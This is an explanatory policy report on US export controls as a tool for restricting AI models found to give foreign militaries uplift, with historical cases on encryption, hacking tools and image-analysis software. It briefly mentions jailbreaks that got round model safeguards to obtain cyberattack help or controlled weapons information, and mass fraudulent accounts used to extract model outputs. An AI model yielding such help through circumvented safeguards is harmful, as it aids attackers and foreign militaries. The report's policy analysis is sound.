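# Export controls on AI model weights as a way to act on findings of military uplift

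## How export licences work and what a finding of military uplift is

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, encryption software and computer chips. Large AI models are also dual-use, and the Commerce Department has used this law on them twice since 2025. The first time was a January 2025 rule on advanced chips and model weights, which it never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026. The second was a June 2026 letter to the AI company Anthropic about two of its models.

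Testers have meanwhile begun to measure what AI models could add to a military's abilities. If a test shows that a model would materially help a foreign army, some institution still has to turn that finding into a rule with penalties before anyone is restricted. Export control law already exists to keep useful technology away from foreign militaries, but whether it suits AI models is disputed. To follow the dispute, readers need to know what the tests measure and how an export licence works.

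### Military uplift

Military uplift is how much a model adds to a user's ability to develop, produce or use weapons, or to conduct military or intelligence operations, compared with what the same user could do without it. For example, a model that gives a missile's range provides no uplift to a general staff that already has the public handbook listing it. A finding of uplift is a documented conclusion, based on testing or analysis, that a particular model gives a stated degree of uplift.

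A US Air Force experiment in Las Vegas in autumn 2025 gives some idea of how large military uplift from AI can be. Military operators from the United States, Canada and Britain, and AI planning tools from several companies, worked on problems such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft that had lost their home base. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, the human planners typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and evaluators judged 48% of these viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action met the same standard.

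A foreign air force that moved from the first pair of numbers to the second would have gained a good deal, though the comparison probably overstates the software's advantage. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the colonel in charge said that the scenario deliberately took the operators outside their normal training, and that the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could read it. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

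A more basic problem is that the experiment compared software with people, so it did not measure uplift. Uplift is the difference in performance between people who have the software and the same people without it. The closest thing to evidence of uplift is one participant's remark, quoted by Henley, that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. A proper uplift test would give two matched groups of planners the same problems, let only one group use the model, and score both.

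Conventional military uplift is help with planning, targeting, intelligence work and the design of ordinary weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs dual-use controls, distinguished it from help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons when explaining its 2025 rule. The distinction is worth keeping because the typical users differ. For chemical and biological weapons, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) focuses on non-experts, who could make such weapons cheaply with protocols and troubleshooting from a model. For conventional uplift, it focuses on foreign armed forces, which would use AI for faster and more accurate decisions, planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for jamming, radar and signals intelligence. Armies already employ experts, so the baseline is higher, and a model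 adds much only if it outperforms those experts or makes up for a shortage of them. Cyberattacks are a mixed case, since a working exploit is useful to both criminals and intelligence services.

Conventional uplift is also the least tested kind. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* reports that only about 2% of AI benchmarks relate to defence, and that most of those cover text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. One exception is a developer's study, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which tested models on tasks such as locating people from fragmentary information and engineering drones to hit a moving target. It found that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that only a small number of highly trained experts could do before.

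### Weights, remote access and outputs

A foreign military can benefit from an American model by holding its weights, using it remotely, or receiving something it produced, and export law treats these three cases differently.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Developers write the model's architecture in code, and an algorithm then uses large amounts of data to adjust the weights until the outputs improve. The architecture is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, as BIS noted, so most of the value lies in the weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. They can also remove the developer's restrictions, adapt the model to malicious ends or study it to build a competitor, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. Nobody can recall a copy once it has left the developer's control.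 Developers keep the weights of closed-weight models private, while anyone can download the weights of open-weight models.

With remote access, the model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, and the weights stay there. The user sends requests through a website or an API (a way for one program to call another). The developer can refuse or log requests and close the user's account, whereas an exporter of machine parts has no such control over how they are used. Lawyers disagree about whether remote access counts as an export.

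An output is the particular text, code or design that the user gets back. Existing law may already cover some outputs, because it defines controlled information by content. Just Security argues that a schematic for a missile guidance system is as sensitive in a chat window as in a leaked document, and that it makes no legal difference that a machine wrote it. The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert who had once done classification work for the State Department to test models from four leading American developers. It asked them plain questions across several categories of weapons, without trying to trick the safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category.

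That is a finding about legal status and only weak evidence of uplift. Nobody built the items to check that the information was right, and the test did not cover whether a foreign weapons engineer would already have had it.

### From item to licence

BIS draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives the President broad authority over dual-use exports. Unlike earlier statutes, ECRA has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS can amend quickly. For example, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites an ECRA provision that lets the bureau issue a final rule without first publishing a proposal and taking comments.

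An exporter first determines whether it has an item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An item can be a physical good, software, or technical information, which the regulations call "technology". Under *Part 734*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the regulations cover all items in the United States, all American-origin items anywhere, foreign goods with enough controlled American content, and certain foreign products made with American technology or equipment. In 2025, BIS treated model weights as an item subject to the EAR. Whether a model as a whole also counts is less settled, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the view that it does as novel.

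Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends first on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which the exporter checks against the destination. The same machine may need a licence for China but not for Canada. The short-lived entry for model weights was 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Unusually, its licence requirement covered every country. An item that is not on the list is labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

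"Most of the time", because a separate set of controls looks at who will receive the item and what for. These can catch things the list misses, as Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls*. In its overview of them, BIS includes:

- nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work;
- organisations on the Entity List, a public register of foreign parties that BIS regards as a threat to US interests;
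- military uses and users in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela;
- military-intelligence uses and users in a similar but not identical group of countries.

The military-use rule applies to every item subject to the EAR for Russia and Belarus, but for China it applies only to items listed in a particular supplement to the regulations. Because of this gap, an unlisted AI model sent to a Chinese army laboratory might need no licence under that rule, unless the laboratory is on the Entity List, the work is military intelligence, or BIS has imposed a specific licence requirement.

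BIS often uses both sorts of control together. Its November 2026 rule on chips added licence requirements by destination for five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. It also added an end-use control on chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

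Where a licence requirement applies, the exporter may still qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission in the regulations that lets a company export without applying if it meets certain conditions. Much commercial encryption software is exported under one. The 2025 rule added new exceptions.

If no exception fits, the company applies to BIS. BIS's *Part 750* gives the bureau nine days to approve the application, return it, signal a refusal, or send it to other departments. Defense, Energy and State may review any application. They have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and a department that fails to answer in time counts as having no objection. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the legal basis. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A dissenting department can appeal to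 a higher committee, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The process must finish or reach the President within 90 days, not counting time spent on steps such as checks on the foreign buyer.

An applicant facing refusal gets notice and 20 days to reply. A licence covers only the items, use and parties in the application, and is subject to any conditions the reviewers attach. BIS can revoke it without notice.

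An export can also happen inside the United States. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there (broadly, someone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident), the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Showing the person a document or describing the technology in conversation counts as a release. AI laboratories employ many foreign nationals, so a control on weights as technology could require a licence for a company's own engineers unless the rule exempts them. Universities and defence contractors manage the same problem with what Just Security calls technology control plans, which combine access logs, staff screening and training.

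Under the U.S. Code, a person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. In civil cases, the maximum penalty in January 2025 was the greater of $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, according to BIS's *Penalties*. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges altogether. If it thinks a violation is imminent, it can do this for up to 180 days without hearing the company first, and other businesses cannot then take part in that company's exports. For a developer with customers all over the world, losing export privileges is probably worse than the fine.

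### Letters to a single company

Writing a new list entry takes time and gives everyone advance notice. BIS can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for specified exports. The name comes from the regulations, which let BIS impose a licence requirement by informing the exporter of it. The military-use provision, for example, lets BIS require a licence for any item because of an "unacceptable risk of use in or diversion to" a military end use in the countries the provision covers. Because it applies to "any item", the provision closes the gap for unlisted items described above.

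According to BIS guidance for exporters (BIS, 2024), each letter sets out which items or activities need a licence, how BIS will judge applications and how to apply. Ignoring a letter is the same offence as ignoring any other licence requirement. Goods already on their way must stop. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, ahead of its October rule on chip exports to China, and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic was the same type.

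The speed of is-informed letters has drawbacks. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) quotes a lawyer who complained that the items in these letters are not on the control list and that exporters do not all get the same treatment. A company with a nearly identical product may receive no letter and have no way of knowing the terms of its rival's.

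### Published software, and the State Department's share

Under the EAR's published exclusion, most unclassified technology and software falls outside the regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". BIS counts posting on a public website as one way to meet this condition. The exclusion has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine produce a gun, but none for AI models. On the ordinary reading, the EAR therefore doesn't cover weights that a developer has posted for anyone to download.

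The exclusion offers less protection for outputs. Just Security argues that a model's reply to one user is not a publication, even if anyone can use the model, and that the reply may combine scattered public facts into something that was never published.

The State Department controls exports of weapons through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which it issues under the Arms Export Control Act. Companies that want to sell items on the ITAR's US Munitions List abroad apply to the department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, as the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026) describes. The EAR do not apply to items under the State Department's exclusive control. ITAR also covers technical data about weapons, and its exemption for public information is narrower than the EAR's because the information must be available through specified channels,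 such as bookshops and libraries.

This division depends on what an item is, and only loosely on how much harm it could do. A general-purpose model that mostly writes code and answers letters fits more naturally under Commerce, however much uplift a tester finds in it, while a model that a contractor trains to steer a particular munition would fit more naturally under State. Classification is harder when a model under Commerce's jurisdiction can write, on request, technical data that State controls.

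### The path from a finding to enforcement

Suppose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, reports that trained engineers design an attack drone in half the time when they use a certain closed-weight model. This test result has no legal effect, so the developer may still sell to anyone it could sell to before.

An official with legal authority then has to decide whether the relevant legal test is met. To issue an is-informed letter on military grounds, the official must find an unacceptable risk that the model will be put to military use by a listed country. To use ECRA's power over emerging technologies, the official must find that the technology is essential to national security. Evidence that the model halves design time helps with both decisions but is not enough for either. The official also has to judge who is likely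 to get the model and whether they could get something as good elsewhere.

BIS would then choose a legal instrument. It could write a new ECCN, amend an end-use rule, send a letter, or use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items whose final classification is still open. Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521 as a way to give all developers the same thresholds.

An export control creates a licence requirement, and the conditions on each licence set the details. They might allow the weights into one named data centre abroad under stated security measures, or allow certain customers and exclude others. They cannot limit the model's use at home. Under the definitions in BIS's scope rules, passing technology or software from one person in the United States to another is not an export if the recipient is not a foreign person. The US military and any American company could therefore keep using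 the model to design drones. That may be what the government wants if the finding is about foreign armies, but this law provides no remedy for a finding about domestic misuse.

Enforcement depends on BIS learning of a breach. Unlike chips, which have to cross a border physically, weights can be sent over a network connection. According to Just Security, remote use leaves "minimal independently discoverable forensic evidence", so the developer's own logs would usually be the best record of who asked a model for what.

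## Three views on whether export law should act on such findings

BIS has the legal power to turn a finding into a restriction, even if it would struggle to enforce one. People disagree about whether it should. Some lawyers and officials think export law is the right instrument. Others want the government to be able to block a dangerous model, but under a new statute with published standards and a right of review. A third group thinks export controls on models defeat their own purpose.

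Most advocates of these three views set them out after June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users worldwide. The letter followed reports of a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that could let users get help with cyberattacks. Not all arguments about that case apply to targeting, planning or weapons design.

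### Export law as the right instrument

The simplest argument for using export law is that it already covers intangible things. BIS has licensed exports of encryption software for decades, and supporters see AI models as the same sort of item. When BIS put closed model weights on the control list in January 2025, it called its expanded controls "necessary to protect U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, writing as an export attorney, finds the government's case for the June letter persuasive. If officials believe that foreign users could unlock a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop the exports at once and argue about the technical merits later, because the government cannot take back what a foreign military has already learned. It can lift the suspension if it proves to be a mistake.

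Export law is also fast. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in October 2026 that the government took two hours to impose controls once Anthropic had declined to withdraw a jailbroken model (Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026). BIS can move quickly partly because its is-informed letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). BIS can therefore restrict a model on military grounds without asking the Pentagon, which probably knows more than anyone about what would help a foreign army.

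Supporters can also point out that Congress and BIS designed these rules to address foreign militaries. The June letter relied partly on a provision about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, which regards much of the letter as novel, accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk under that provision. A finding that a model helps a foreign army would fit such a provision better than a finding about harms such as fraud or job losses.

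Breaking an export control is expensive too. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his written statement for the July hearing, Kessler (2026) put BIS's monetary penalties at $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. In one recent case, BIS fined Cadence Design Systems $95 million for illegally exporting chip-design software. None of the cases he listed involved an AI model.

The threat of a control may also help testers get access. A June 2026 executive order lets developers show the government their models up to 30 days before release but doesn't require them to. One congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that developers now know about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if they ignore the voluntary route. If he is right, export law gives reluctant developers a reason to grant the early access that testers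 need to make a finding before release.

Kessler described the letter to Anthropic as a step towards objective standards across the government, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). When asked whether public rules for the whole industry would follow, he said, "I think that's going to happen."

But Kessler himself says BIS has too few people. Its enforcement unit had 299 positions, 25 officials stationed overseas, and more cases than it could handle, and he asked Congress for 669 positions. S&P Global also cites a calculation by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Controls on who receives a model work less well if that list is out of date.

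Michael endorsed export controls as a way to keep AI companies in line, which is a different aim from keeping a capability away from foreign armies. An official who wants leverage over a company does not need a finding of uplift, and an outsider who cannot see the evidence behind a letter cannot tell which aim it serves.

### A power to block models, but under a statute

Advocates of a statute accept much of the case for acting. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the letter, Anthropic endorsed a government power to block unsafe deployments but wanted it to come from a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company also complained that the letter gave no details of the national security concern.

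Anthropic also disputed the threshold. As it understood the evidence, the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. No developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so, the company argued, a rule that recalled models on such evidence would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but it had taken the position before the letter. Two days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory testing and a power to block releases. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists the risks he wanted a qualified third party to test: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.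 Conventional military uplift is not on the list. Under a statute limited to those risks, the government could block a model that helps with hacking, but testers might never check whether it helps an army find targets.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, makes the legal version of the argument. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the authority for the June letter "plausible", but thinks its strength depends on what the government tries to control. Weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But remote users never receive them, so a control on weights would instead restrict the developer's foreign employees, including some of the researchers it needs to fix the problem. Dangerous outputs arguably also count as controlled technology, but it is far from clear that remote use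 does.

For a model that runs only on the developer's computers, the legal authority for export controls is clearest where the controls do least to stop a foreign customer. Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to set the standards and the process.

Others worry more about abuse. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But Conner is concerned that a president could next use the same power to secretly give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other, or to hold back a company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. These cases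 are hypothetical, but Conner thinks the threat has already changed behaviour. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

Conner suggests that Congress may need to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models. Any restriction would come with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. He would apply these safeguards no matter which legal authority the president used, so they would also cover export orders.

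Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes a more detailed plan. The government would publish which capabilities trigger a review, how it distinguishes a bug that a patch can fix from a national emergency, what notice a company gets, and how the company can appeal. CAISI would evaluate models, and BIS could enforce a restriction only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. Before suspending public access to a model, the government would have to find broad, ongoing harm and send that finding to Congress within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

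This plan keeps BIS as the enforcer, so it partly reforms export control rather than simply replacing it. One weakness, which the article raises, is that a company may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to a restriction. The article responds that the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

The Atlantic Council article also objects that export controls work by targeting a defined end use, such as developing a weapon, and are poorly suited to taking a whole service offline. That was a fair complaint about the June letter, which covered all foreign nationals. It would apply less to a control based on a good finding of military uplift, because such a finding would identify the military task the model helps with.

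Waiting for a statute is a problem because Congress has not passed one, although members have proposed several. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* predicts that until it does, the government will rely on "ad hoc legal contortions" through export controls and similar powers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that Commerce may have no alternative to one-off private letters unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. On this view, export law is at most a stopgap, though the government may need it for some time.

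### Controls on models as self-defeating

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. An inspector can check a machine's serial number and visit the site to see whether it is still there. There is no comparable check for a model in the cloud, where customers sign up with an email address, can hide their location with cheap software, and do not have to state their nationality. The June letter also did not prevent an American user from asking Fable a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

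I would put the point about chokepoints more narrowly.

The developer of a hosted model can cut off access at its servers, as Anthropic did for every user within hours. But the company had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones. A developer that checked its customers' identities could be more selective, although those customers could still forward the model's answers to others.

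Model weights are harder to contain than physical goods once they get out, because copying them costs almost nothing. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a post on the International Center for Law and Economics blog, Stout (2026) doubts that export controls do lasting good even for physical goods. He cites a study by Ernest Liu and colleagues of a 2007 US rule on exports to China. The study found that imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. Stout concludes that export controls gain time at best.

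He wants developers to police access to their models instead, since they can see new accounts, payments and query patterns long before a regulator can. *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, an earlier piece on the same blog, Truth on the Market, compares AI to malware rather than uranium and predicts that its governance will look more like fraud prevention than nonproliferation.

Stout's own evidence suggests that this would also be difficult. He reports Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A foreign military could presumably open accounts the same way. His argument about copying is strongest for open-weight models, his main subject. The weights of a closed model have not spread yet, so a licence requirement could still stop the developer from sending them to a foreign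 buyer.

Another argument is that rivals will supply the customers a restriction cuts off. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, grant that denying rivals a model with strong cyber abilities "deserves a fair hearing", but think that it fails in practice. The day after the June letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and advertised it as available across borders. Z.ai must have trained the model before the letter, so the release is evidence that competitors can use a restriction in their marketing, but not that the restriction created the competitor. Still, foreign customers who fear losing access have a reason to switch.

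The case for a control depends partly on how long it would delay foreign laboratories. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* says that Chinese laboratories may take longer to match Mythos because they have fewer chips and American companies are making their models harder to copy, but it puts the delay at "months, or a year at most". That may be too short to justify a software company's lost sales, but it could be very useful to an air force facing a war in the next year.

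A control on one model may not contain the capability for long. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* describes a case in which several AI agents working together replicated what a restricted frontier model could do. Testers who examine models one at a time could miss this.

Opponents also argue that controls take tools away from defenders. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* summarises an open letter in which security experts argued that the restriction on Fable weakened American defenders without doing much to constrain adversaries, because similar abilities already existed in other models, including a Chinese one. This objection is serious in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need to find the same flaws. It is weaker for conventional military uplift, because few civilians need a model that can engineer a drone to hit a moving target, although allied armies might.

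Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* opposes export controls on open models but supports some restrictions on release. It argues that export controls would force developers to check who was downloading their models, which would end open release, while thieves and intermediaries would still obtain copies. The controls would also do little about domestic misuse. The article proposes instead that developers assess each model against what is already available, under independent oversight. A model that could help design biological weapons might go only to vetted researchers, while less risky models stayed open.

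That assessment is close to a test of uplift, since it measures what a model adds for a particular user. According to the article, this varies because China may already have powerful closed models, whereas smaller states and non-state groups may depend more on open ones. The same model could therefore give a militia a lot of uplift and the Chinese army very little.

### Where the views agree and where they part

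Loveless observes that Anthropic and the government agreed that the state may restrict dangerous AI exports but disagreed about the threshold and the process. Many opponents of export controls on models also accept some restriction. Just Security's article on open models proposes limiting the release of the most dangerous ones, and Graylin and Rosenwasser want firmer regulation at home. They point out that China requires a security assessment before public release and that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025.

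Testing before restricting also has broad support. Kessler told Congress that the assessment behind the June letter was a job for CAISI, which the Atlantic Council article would also put in charge of evaluations. Hardly anyone defends private letters as a permanent system. Kessler expects public rules, though he said he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". House members had already written to Commerce in June to ask what authority it was relying on, how it evaluated models and what framework it would use in future (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

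The remaining disagreements come down to six points:

- Supporters of export law think that licences and penalties can hold back software, while opponents think that copies and answers will get out anyway.
- Some would control every model above a technical threshold, such as the computing power used in training, while others would require a finding about the particular model.
- BIS acted in June on the government's own undisclosed assessment of the risk, while the Atlantic Council article would require a written CAISI finding and proof of broad, ongoing harm.
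- The June letter treated remote access as an export, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls "a considerable stretch" because users never see the weights or code.
- Opponents think that published and foreign models leave little for a control to protect, while supporters think that even a short delay can be worth having.
- Kessler expects public standards to grow out of the present system, while advocates of a statute doubt that companies will get fair notice, evidence and appeal under ECRA unless Congress requires it.

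## Earlier controls on encryption, hacking tools, image analysis and gun files

Earlier export controls provide some evidence of whether a licence requirement can limit the spread of software. The United States has controlled exports of encryption, tools for breaking into computers, software that trains neural networks to read aerial images, and files that let a machine make a gun. These controls worked better than opponents of controls on AI models tend to acknowledge. However, they worked mainly on companies with a product to sell and did badly against people who wanted to give their code away.

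### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The American government controlled encryption exports to protect its own eavesdropping. In a statement that the Ninth Circuit quoted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a State Department official said the spread of encryption products would help foreign intelligence targets keep information from the United States. He pointed to the use of encryption to hide military communications on the battlefield and aboard ships and submarines.

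Encryption therefore gave foreign forces military uplift, although nobody tied the control to a measured amount of uplift. Large armies already had their own ciphers, so commercial products probably mattered more to smaller states and to the terrorists and drug smugglers the official also mentioned.

Until 1996 most encryption software was on the US Munitions List, so the State Department licensed it as a weapon. The list described it by function, as software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". This description covered programs for keeping business letters private as well as programs made for a navy.

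In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary users encrypt their email. Other people put it on the internet, and copies soon turned up abroad. The first version used a weak cipher that Zimmermann had designed, but a version released in September 1992 replaced it with a strong one. In 1993 the Customs Service opened a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed it in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code (the program as programmers write it) as a book. The government did not restrict printed code, so anyone could carry the book overseas. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version of PGP and turned it back into a working program.

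The government had more success with commercial software. It let companies export encryption if it was weak. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. From 1992, companies could get quick approval for mass-market products with keys of up to 40 bits, or about 1.1 trillion possibilities. So Netscape made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for nearly everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the export version in eight days, using idle time on his institution's computers.

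In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, while products designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List. The White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996) cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the importance of the market to American companies. The Commerce Department published its rule that December (Federal Register, 1996). The rule followed a plan to let Americans use stronger products while building a worldwide system for managing keys. Under the plan, companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a system that would keep a spare key that police could get with legal authority.

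The transfer did not loosen the controls much at first. The new rules covered every destination and made case-by-case review the default. They also counted posting code on a website as an export, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it.

*Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) dealt with two objections that people now raise about AI models: that foreigners could get the same thing elsewhere, and that code is information. On the first, Clinton determined that exports could do harm even where comparable products existed abroad, and that the government could not argue the point in public or in court without exposing secrets. He therefore ordered that the export statute's provisions on foreign availability would not apply, though the Secretary of Commerce could still choose to consider it. On the second,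 he said the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity", whatever information it might also convey, and ordered that it should not count as "technology". BIS, by contrast, classed model weights as technology when it listed them under 4E091 in 2025.

The key-length limits lasted only a few more years. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American companies complained that they were losing sales to these foreign products, and more than half the members of the House sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls. The government was also fighting several lawsuits. In January 2000 the Commerce Department relented and let companies export retail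 products of any key length to most countries after a one-time review. It also let anyone post source code online after emailing the government the code's web address.

By the end of 1992, the export control had failed to keep strong encryption from determined foreign users, but for most of the decade it did keep strong encryption out of the products that most foreigners used. An agency that intercepts communications in bulk would have valued that highly. The control also weakened security for civilians, some of whom were affected long afterwards. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

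### Hacking tools

The control on hacking tools began with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states, now 42, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items and then control them under their own laws. In December 2013 its members added entries on "intrusion software", which they defined as software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections to extract or change data, or to make the device run someone else's instructions. They did so partly because European companies had been selling such tools to governments that used them against dissidents, and partly because they thought that tools for intelligence gathering could harm international security.

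Negotiators controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it. They deliberately left the software itself off the list, because the victim of an attack might otherwise have needed a licence to send a sample to a foreign antivirus company.

The technology entry caused most of the problems. Technical information about how to exploit a software flaw can help someone build an attack, but a researcher also has to give it to the software's maker to get the flaw fixed.

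BIS proposed an American version in May 2015. It would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for tools that used flaws unknown to the software's maker. Security researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a bug to a foreign company or, under the rule on deemed exports, even to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office. Google said it might have to apply for thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. BIS received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile, and never put the proposal into force.

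The United States asked the other members for changes. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and to limit the software entry to tools that generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion software. BIS issued its own rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send these items to most customers without applying for a licence. The exception is much narrower for government customers in countries of concern, and it does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that the customer will break into systems without their owners' permission.

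The control survived, but only after being narrowed to particular customers and purposes. The United States took eight years to turn the agreement into a working rule, a long time compared with the life of an AI model.

Some evidence suggests that licensing has restrained sellers. Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company, in 2016. In 2023 German prosecutors charged former managers of the spyware maker FinFisher with selling to Turkey without a licence. But the restraint depends on how strict the licensing government is. NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware, sold to foreign governments with Israel's permission. The United States responded in November 2021 by putting NSO on the Entity List.

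### Software that reads aerial images

BIS's first control aimed specifically at AI software took effect on 6 January 2020. It covered software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used for recognising images, to analyse geospatial imagery. A military analyst can use such software to mark some missile launchers in a large set of satellite photographs and have it search for the rest.

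BIS used the 0Y521 series, a set of temporary entries it created in 2012 for items not yet on the control list that it thinks should be. It can add an item that gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or add one for foreign policy reasons. The Y stands for the kind of item, so software becomes 0D521. An entry lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. BIS can extend it for two more years if the United States has proposed the control to other governments, and beyond that only if the under secretary who runs BIS determines that this is in the national interest.

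The legal standard for using the series is close to a finding of military uplift, though BIS can apply it without test results. The imagery entry required a licence for every destination except Canada.

It was also extremely narrow. To fall under it, a program had to do all of the following:

- give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects in images and collecting positive and negative examples;
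- standardise the scale, colour and rotation of the positive examples;
- train the network to detect the object from the examples;
- use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching rotational patterns.

A company could apparently avoid the control by leaving out the graphical interface. The control also did not cover programs that trained other kinds of network, such as the transformers that many developers now use for images, or general tools for building neural networks, which nobody had designed specially for this purpose. Nor did it cover the trained network itself as a separate item, which a foreign army would most want if it could not train its own.

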